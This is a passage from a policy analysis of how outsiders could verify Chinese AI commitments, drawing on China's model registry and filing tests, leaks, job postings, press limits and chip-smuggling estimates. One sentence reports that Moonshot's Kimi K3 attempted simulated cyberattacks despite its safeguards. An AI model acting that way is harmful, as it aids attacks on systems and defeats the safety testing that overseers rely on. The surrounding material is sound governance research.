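The registry began with rules that took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news stories a user sees. In January 2023 the government extended the registry to "deep synthesis", meaning artificial text, images, sound and video. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that these later rules cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer the service. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the origins of both sets of rules and treats the registry as a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

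A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". The legal definition, reproduced in Li and Xu's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, covers forums, chat groups, short videos, live streams and anything else that lets the public express opinions or could move people to act together. The requirement therefore depends on a service's public audience rather than its model's capability, so a very capable model with no public users does not have to be filed.

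The company has ten working days after launch to file. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* translates the registry's user manual. The form has fields for the number of monthly users, the algorithm's type and version, whether it uses biometric data, and a security assessment that the company writes itself. Sheehan and Du (2022) studied screenshots in the same manual and concluded in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that companies had to name every data set they used for training. Pekingnology read that part of the form as optional. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. A Chinese law scholar told the Taipei Times (2022) that the CAC asks only for basic information but might seek more during an investigation.

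The published descriptions are short. According to Sheehan and Du, the social network Weibo described its "hot search" list as the sum of three kinds of popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". They point out that an outsider could have guessed this. The entry for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is a little more informative. It lists the behaviour that the app tracks, from clicks to purchases, and describes a model that estimates how likely a user is to respond to each video. It adds that the app mixes in unfamiliar subjects and a random item to keep users out of an "information cocoon". But it omits the weight of each signal, which a rival would most want to know.

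### The filing for generative AI

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Their text added little to the existing rules, requiring providers of influential public services to carry out a security assessment and file under the existing registry rules. In practice, the CAC built a second, stricter procedure. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through this procedure in 2024. The lawyers called the older registry largely a formality and said that the newer filing involved repeated tests of the model.

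Guangzhou's official guide to both systems sets out the newer procedure:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets a form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents, which include a security report, the rules it used for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives officials technical access to the model and two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters and one without.
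4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company changes it and applies again.
5. The national CAC repeats the review and the tests, then issues a filing number.

An app that only calls on a model already filed goes through a lighter process, called registration, and does not need a security report.

Officials can use the two kinds of account to see what a model would say if the company's filters failed. Foreigners can test open-weight models this way, but the Chinese government can also test closed ones.

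Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews mostly support Sheehan, since officials could keep a service offline until its developer had fixed it. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often models fail.

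Much of the testing concerns politics. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. In February 2024 a national standards committee published detailed security requirements. Jia Kai notes in a policy brief from Tsinghua University that these were not compulsory in themselves but gave officials a reference for judging a service. The requirements listed 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. None specifically covered helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A model could pass if at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers were acceptable. That threshold may be good enough for political content, but it would be far too low for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

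A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subjects since November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, with a note expressing doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### What the public can see

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

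Foreign companies also file. Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists seven services that run on phones and completed the filing in July, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. If Apple went through the usual procedure, Chinese officials tested an American company's product before its launch.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* reproduces many of the public records. One belongs to Cainiao, the logistics arm of Alibaba.

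| Field | Entry | What a foreign analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Filing number | ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116 | The number spells out the province, the model's name and a date |
| Model | Cainiao logistics large model | Its likely purpose |
| Developer | Cainiao | Which company is responsible for it |
| Province | Zhejiang | Which local office handled the filing |
| Date in the number | 16 January 2024 | Roughly when the model was ready for official review |

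The record does not include the model's parameter count, training compute, chip type or any test results. It also does not show whether Cainiao trained the model from scratch or adapted someone else's.

### Using the records as data

These records are more useful together than individually. Kendra Schaefer, who wrote the Trivium China study, collected 3,739 records up to April 2025, 3,234 from the older registry and 505 from the newer filing. She used DeepSeek's model to sort them by industry and checked a sample of 500. She also looked up the developers' ownership in Chinese state databases.

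State-linked entities had filed about 22 per cent of the tools, and foreign companies 0.5 per cent. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, while DeepSeek had three, so the number of filings is a poor guide to a company's ability. The descriptions of 971 tools included "large model", but Schaefer suspects that most were lightly altered copies of better-known models. She estimates that about 650 companies were doing more advanced work, because they offered tools to other businesses instead of only running consumer apps.

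Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and also found that private companies led development. State-owned firms played a smaller role, with China Telecom, for example, having filed five models and China Mobile three. Five provinces accounted for over 80 per cent of the activity. The number of new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which is consistent with a review that usually takes two to five months.

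Qian warns that local governments pay companies to file. One Shanghai district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some entries may therefore reflect the subsidy more than a serious attempt to build something new.

These studies are good evidence that many private companies, rather than one state programme, build China's publicly visible AI. To keep a pledge, Beijing would therefore have to control hundreds of competing firms as well as its own agencies. The studies can't show whether a state programme exists out of public view.

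### What the lists leave out

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Military systems and models sold only abroad need no filing. A Chinese developer could use a powerful model internally for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, without appearing on any list.

New model versions mostly don't appear in the filings either. Qian found that a family of models usually appears as one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are both listed as "DeepSeek". The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, although Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in that period.

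A model's absence from the lists is therefore weak evidence of secrecy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. A missing model might be a research project, a new version of a filed one, or still under review. Its owner might also be ignoring the rules. In its July 2026 AI newsletter, the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the generative AI lists, though the newsletter's headline does not separate unfiled products from those that broke other rules.

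Some Chinese scholars want the registry to be more open. Liu Tianlong (2025), a law student in Chongqing, argues that the rules do not make clear what companies must file and lack a proper mechanism for making the filings public.

### What Beijing knows about its own companies

The United States has no national registry of this kind, so its officials cannot look up every public chatbot in the country, let alone the keywords each one blocks. Chinese regulators have information on a wider range of products, but it is not clear that they know those products in more depth. American agencies test some of the most capable models for skills such as hacking, sometimes before release, and California receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The CAC's procedure does not cover internal models and, as far as the published requirements show, it does not cover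 most dangers from skills such as hacking.

The CAC may also struggle to understand what it collects. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting in the registry's early days at which ByteDance staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to officials. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had since outsourced its model tests to agencies that Bit Wise could not identify.

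The private file matters most for pledges that bind companies, because a government can't keep such a pledge for companies it does not understand or control.

| Kind of pledge | What the private file would give Beijing | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | A list of developers to question | Training compute, and any warning before a run |
| Limits on military use | Almost nothing | Military systems |
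| Safety testing | Test accounts and the power to delay a launch | Internal models and most new versions |
| Incident reporting | A responsible company for each service | Accidents during research |

Beijing already has most of the system it would need for safety testing. It could add questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons to the existing tests and refuse a filing number to any model that failed, but it does not seem to do so now. In July 2026, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting simulated cyberattacks. Either the review does not screen for this, or K3 avoided a new review because the Kimi family was already on the list.

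The procedure is much less suited to enforcing a limit on training. A company submits a finished model, so officials would learn of an illegal run only after it had ended. The documents listed in the Guangzhou guide also do not include a statement of training compute. The CAC could ask for one, but it would need records from data centres or power companies to verify it.

The file would also make it harder for Beijing to blame a company for a breach, at least when officials had tested the service and let it launch. But foreigners cannot read the file, so it does not help them detect a breach unless Beijing shares it. Under a pledge on safety testing, Beijing could give Washington the results for particular models. American testers could then rerun the tests on any model with open weights, but for a closed model they would need an account like the ones the CAC receives.

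## Competition, press and leaks inside China

Chinese AI companies reveal a good deal that no regulator requires, because they compete for staff, customers and money. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), Lin, a former CIA analyst, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. Lin counts 5,100 AI firms and more than 30 provincial governments that back rival companies. On this account, foreigners can learn about China's AI industry from many people with different interests, because it does not behave like one closed organisation.

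Companies have to tell the engineers they recruit what the work involves, and engineers take knowledge with them when they leave. Lin writes that firms including ByteDance and Tencent have recruited rivals' researchers, sometimes offering millions, and that the frontier companies are all within a two-hour flight of each other. A researcher who changes jobs knows roughly how large the old employer's training runs were. The new employer can learn this first, and foreigners find out only if someone there talks.

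Price wars give outsiders a rougher kind of evidence. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. A low price may mean that a company has found a cheap way to run its models or that it is selling at a loss. Lin says price wars have destroyed margins across the industry, so a price is hard to interpret unless someone explains how the company set it.

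Investors ask founders to explain their confidential plans before committing money. In June 2026 ChainCatcher, a news site, reported that DeepSeek had halved the minimum investment it would accept because few Chinese funds could put in the original amount at once. DeepSeek also preferred investors with no stake in another developer of large models, but almost every leading fund had one. Some investors who hear a founder's plans may therefore own part of a rival.

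Reporters compete for the same information. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom gives interviews, but he gave two, in 2023 and 2024, to a publication owned by the business-news company 36Kr. In the first, he said his stock had grown from one chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. Yao (2026) recalls the interviews in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), an article about a much larger disclosure.

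### The DeepSeek transcript

On 20 May 2026 Liang talked to investors behind closed doors for 3 hours and 44 minutes. Fragments circulated among Chinese investors and AI specialists for about a month, according to Phoenix's finance site, and a 42-page transcript spread on the evening of 22 July. Someone had produced it with speech-recognition software and tidied it up with AI, without marking who was speaking. Yao searched Chinese and foreign websites for the recording but did not find it.

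Chinese outlets quickly covered the transcript. Phoenix's finance site had published a summary by 8:50 the next morning. Two hours later, the business site Huxiu posted what it called the full text, warning that it had not heard the recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the document. State-owned Yicai covered the transcript the same day, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

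Li and Wen (2026) reported in the financial newspaper National Business Daily that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek had verified the transcript. Their article was titled *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"). DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions and still had not officially confirmed the document by 26 July, according to Feng (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

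One unnamed investor is weak evidence for a document this important, but other evidence is consistent with it. Yao notes that on 22 May, two months before the transcript spread, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek's managers were telling potential investors that research would come before quick profits. The newsletter writer Linas checked Liang's pricing rule, under which new hardware should pay for itself in ten months. Hardware that did so and lasted five years would bring in six times its cost, a profit of 500 per cent. That is close to the theoretical profit margin of 545 per cent that DeepSeek published in 2025. A forger could have used both public facts, so the investor's word is still the main evidence. Because the transcription was automatic, single words and numbers are also less reliable than the general sense.

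| Subject | Liang's reported remark | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in hand | About 20,000 "H-equivalent", most of them delivered in the previous month or two | At 40 per cent of theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips from Huawei | 16,000 Ascend 950s | He said that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take 200,000 |
| Size of models | About 800 billion active parameters in the world's largest, tens of billions in China's | DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion, and Kimi K3, which came out two months later, has 104 billion |
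| Gap with American labs | Figures ranging from six months to two years | CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind |

The number of chips is the most useful figure for checking a limit on training. If it is right, and "H" means the H100 or something similar, DeepSeek could hardly have finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own chips by the time of the meeting. But in a day and a half the same chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. Liang also had a reason to stress how few chips he had, because he was asking for money to buy more.

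DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng spoke about Huawei's chips with more confidence than the numbers support. He expected everyone to accept within a year that software for Chinese chips was good enough, leaving manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck. Kuai Keji's *DeepSeek梁文锋：英伟达CUDA正自掘坟墓 华为可完全平替英伟达* (2026) put the most patriotic part of his remarks in its headline, that Nvidia is digging its own grave and that Huawei can fully replace it. The headline left out his caveats that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Huawei's arrived two years later.

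Liang's most sensitive remark was about chips from elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said that China's bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He may have meant chips that American export controls bar it from buying. But Lin reports that Beijing also stops Chinese companies from buying some American chips that Washington would allow them to buy, so he could have meant chips that break Chinese rules. Liang may have wanted to reassure investors about supply, though the boast was risky. Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript's most quotable lines, includes nine items on computing power and chips but not this one. The editors may have left it out from caution, or may have preferred other lines.

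Liang also promised, according to Phoenix's finance summary, that DeepSeek will not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one inside. The fuller wording in Phoenix Tech's digest is narrower, saying that the published model is the same as the one DeepSeek deploys. That would be true even if its researchers were using a better model that customers had not yet seen. Liang also said that the next model should first of all make DeepSeek's own work more efficient. Outsiders can check the narrower promise by comparing the published weights with DeepSeek's paid service.

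*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round soon after the leak, partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. The company had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, weeks after closing a first round worth $7 billion. ChinaTalk adds that Liang postponed plans to sell shares to the public. DeepSeek had told investors about the suspension only by word of mouth, yet Bloomberg had the story by 25 July.

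The transcript came out after nine weeks, which is less time than a 100-day training run takes. But Liang had chosen to share this information with a roomful of outsiders, which a company hiding a forbidden run would not do. Founders who saw what happened to DeepSeek will probably tell investors less.

### What job advertisements reveal

Job advertisements are public, so analysts can read them without a leak. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected listings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for Epoch AI. They noted the skills, software and places that each employer named, and inferred from these what it was using or planning to build.

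One ByteDance listing asked for an engineer to speed up the system that runs its models, using Nvidia's CUDA programming software and another Nvidia tool. Wu and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia chips. A second listing gave priority to people who knew chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Z.ai boasted in a listing that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

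The job listings also showed where companies were building data centres. DeepSeek advertised for help running one in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot sought people to combine rented computing with its own centres. In its January prospectus, MiniMax described no training clusters of its own, but by June it was hiring for "company-level self-built data centers". An analyst could learn of the change before MiniMax published its next accounts.

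Some of the study's findings depend on how the researchers counted. If listings that gave no figure count as zero, American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese companies for 1.6. Among listings that gave a figure, the Chinese average rises to 3.4. The listings didn't mention computing rented abroad, which matters for export controls, and they gave no quantities, so an analyst can learn from them that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips but not whether it has 10,000 or a million. A company that wanted to hide a project could also leave the details out of its listings or move existing staff to the project.

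### What a Chinese newspaper can print

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes a much more closed country. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a planned national online ID system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang argues that the state has dismantled the independent groups, public-interest law and investigative journalism that might together challenge it and the big technology companies.

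Founders are under pressure too. After the American company Meta bought the Chinese AI start-up Manus in December 2025, Chinese authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country during an investigation. In April they ordered the companies to undo the deal. Wang also cites Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who largely vanished from public view for years after criticising financial regulators.

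Wang writes about public debate rather than the detection of cheating, and her account is compatible with the DeepSeek leak. She acknowledges that Chinese people can discuss scams and job losses, especially when they frame their concerns as a matter of responsible governance. The articles she says censors removed challenged policy, whereas Liang's remarks did not, and much of what he said about Chinese chips suited the government. Printing his remarks was much less risky for a newspaper than printing evidence of a secret training run ordered by the state would be.

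No Chinese newspaper is known to have exposed the central government secretly breaching an international agreement. The nearest precedents concern disease. In April 2003 China's health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases of the respiratory disease SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to state television and the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix that a single military hospital had 60. Neither broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account within days, and by 20 April the government had raised the city's total to more than 300 and dismissed the minister.

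In late February 2020, the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that health officials had told laboratories in early January to stop testing samples of the new coronavirus and to destroy them. The article soon disappeared from Caixin's website, but readers had already made copies. The report is the best evidence that a Chinese business publication will sometimes print what officials want hidden. But the epidemic had by then killed thousands of people, many of whom had relatives and doctors who were ready to talk, and a forbidden AI training run would have no such witnesses.

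Foreign governments can learn from a story the Chinese public never reads, as long as someone gets it out of the country. Fear of punishment is therefore a bigger obstacle than censorship. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu, then 71, to seven years in prison for giving a confidential Communist Party directive on ideology to a Chinese-language outlet abroad. Someone who revealed a secret military AI programme could expect harsher punishment. American leakers of classified documents also go to prison, as Daniel Hale did, but American newspapers can usually print the leaked material and keep investigating.

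Competition, press and leaks are more likely to expose a company that breaks a limit on training for its own profit than a breach ordered by Beijing. Former employees, investors and rivals might all know something about a company's own breach, and a rival would gain by exposing it. If Beijing had ordered the breach, the same people would risk prosecution for revealing a state secret. State investment may blur this distinction. A national AI fund took part in DeepSeek's first funding round, for example, and the fund's managers may treat facts about the company's chips as a government matter.

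Outsiders can find less evidence about the other kinds of pledge. Military developers have little reason to hold investor meetings, and without independent investigators, an accident inside a laboratory would become public only if an employee risked reporting it. A researcher who changed jobs might reveal that a former employer skipped its safety tests, but investors are unlikely to ask about them. ChinaTalk found no mention of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly anything people can) in almost four hours of talk about it.

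## Chip smuggling and what it shows about Chinese compute

American export controls have barred China from buying the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls a year later. Some of those chips have reached China anyway through diversion, which means redirecting legally sold chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Companies do not report these chips as sales to China, so analysts have to estimate their number from the cases that come to light.

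### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The researchers began with a database of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting. They left out attempts known to have failed.

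| Alleged source | Chips | H100e | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Indictment and one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips, and a criminal investigation |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 | Indictments, a plea deal and press reports |
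| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the total. Their H100e figures are much higher than their chip counts because many of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200s, which each have about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100.

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. But reporters and prosecutors also miss part of the trade. Epoch AI corrects for both problems, roughly as follows:

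smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the detection rate. If about 300,000 H100e did reach China and that was 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 375,000. At 10 per cent, it would be 3 million.

Epoch AI also discounts the allegations, assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It takes off roughly another fifth for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 150,000. Dividing by the study's median detection rate of 25 per cent then gives about 600,000, not far from the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion. Detection rates of 80 and 10 per cent give about 190,000 and 1.5 million, which almost matches the simulation's 90 per cent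 interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

Epoch AI based its 25 per cent detection rate partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It expected smuggling to be easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The rate is therefore the share of smuggled chips that are eventually discovered, and the chance of noticing a shipment before its buyer finishes a training run must be lower.

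### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI based a second estimate on the market inside China, where reporters have easily found sellers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the next month and spoke to 11. Many sellers handled dozens of chips a month, but one described a single order for 2,000. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China between April and July, after the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers.

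The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by their yearly sales, then added an allowance for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. For example, 75 sellers averaging 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000. If dealers handled 82 per cent of the trade, the study's median assumption, the total would be about 146,000. Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median for 2024 and 2025 together was 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A few big dealers could account for much of the upper end of that range. One reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months.

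Epoch AI got its combined figure by averaging random samples from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000, above the midpoint of the two separate medians, because an unusually high sample raises an average more than an unusually low one reduces it. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both estimates depend on press investigations, and five of the smaller cases appear in the evidence for both.

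### How other estimates compare

Researchers at two other organisations have used similar methods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. Aqib Zakaria added an estimate for 2025 in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The figures below are medians in H100e with 90 per cent intervals, mostly taken from Epoch AI's comparison.

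| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer when counted in chips. Epoch AI estimated 466,000 chips over the two years, and the other two estimates add up to about 378,000. The gap in H100e is wider because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. ChinaTalk also counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100.

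The agreement is less reassuring because the three teams' evidence overlaps. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. A single new case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro indictment.

### What customs records add

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on reporters finding dealers. When one country ships goods to another, both should record the trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers had the same mix of chips and prices as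 those in the Supermicro case, they would contain the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they went next, so a Malaysian server sold through Singapore could appear in only one set of figures. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. But false export declarations would produce the same gap, and Malaysian officials have found some. They seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. Both shipments had been declared by the exporter as ordinary components. The October shipment was worth about 0.4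 per cent of the gap in the trade figures.

The Chinese government's figures are the more complete half of this comparison. Importers in China may have had less reason to disguise the servers, because reselling them there is legal. Beijing might well stop publishing such figures if they revealed breaches of a Chinese pledge.

Counting individual chips in public records produces far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips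 that the documents mentioned explicitly. Such records are good evidence that particular buyers have restricted chips, but they are poor evidence of how many there are in China.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If their method is sound, a published model can sometimes reveal what kind of hardware its developer used, but not how many chips the developer had or whether they were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

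### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and a court has moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

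Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all in April and May 2025, although Epoch AI reads other passages as implying at least half of the $2.5 billion. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the whole scheme, they contained about 29,000 H100e. Running together at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Prosecutors brought charges about ten months after the deliveries. The Commerce Department had already put a hold on shipments to the company buying the servers, so officials knew of the problem well before the public did.

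Megaspeed has not faced a trial. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, while Nvidia located equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, or could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count. On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of describing the unfinished investigation:

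- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not confirm that any of its chips had reached China. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore has been investigating the company separately since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed told them that Alice Huang had left in August 2025.

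Megaspeed kept buying chips after it came under suspicion. Most of the missing chips were Blackwells, which Nvidia began shipping in quantity only at the very end of 2024, so Megaspeed must have received most of the missing chips around the time the American investigation began or later. If those chips did go to China, the US government was already watching the company when they went.

Enforcement has since increased. The Department of Justice says 17 people have been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. American policymakers are also considering technology that would let regulators check a chip's location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses the technology's uses and limits with a researcher from CSET, a centre at Georgetown. Location checks could reveal a missing shipment sooner than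 an audit of a company's warehouses.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's first article added smuggled chips to every other source of Chinese computing power.

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments and press reports |
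| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders, press reports and an allowance for undiscovered deals |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

On these figures, China had access to about 14 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e, or 9 per cent without the rented chips. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips make up a quarter of the hardware inside China, while Epoch AI estimates about a third, with the top of its range at more than half.

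In the second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much computing China needs. He added up the demand from chatbots, businesses, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and arrived at 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that the chips serving users are busy 55 per cent of the time, so there must be about 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brought the minimum to roughly 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20 per cent of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, since many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

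558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

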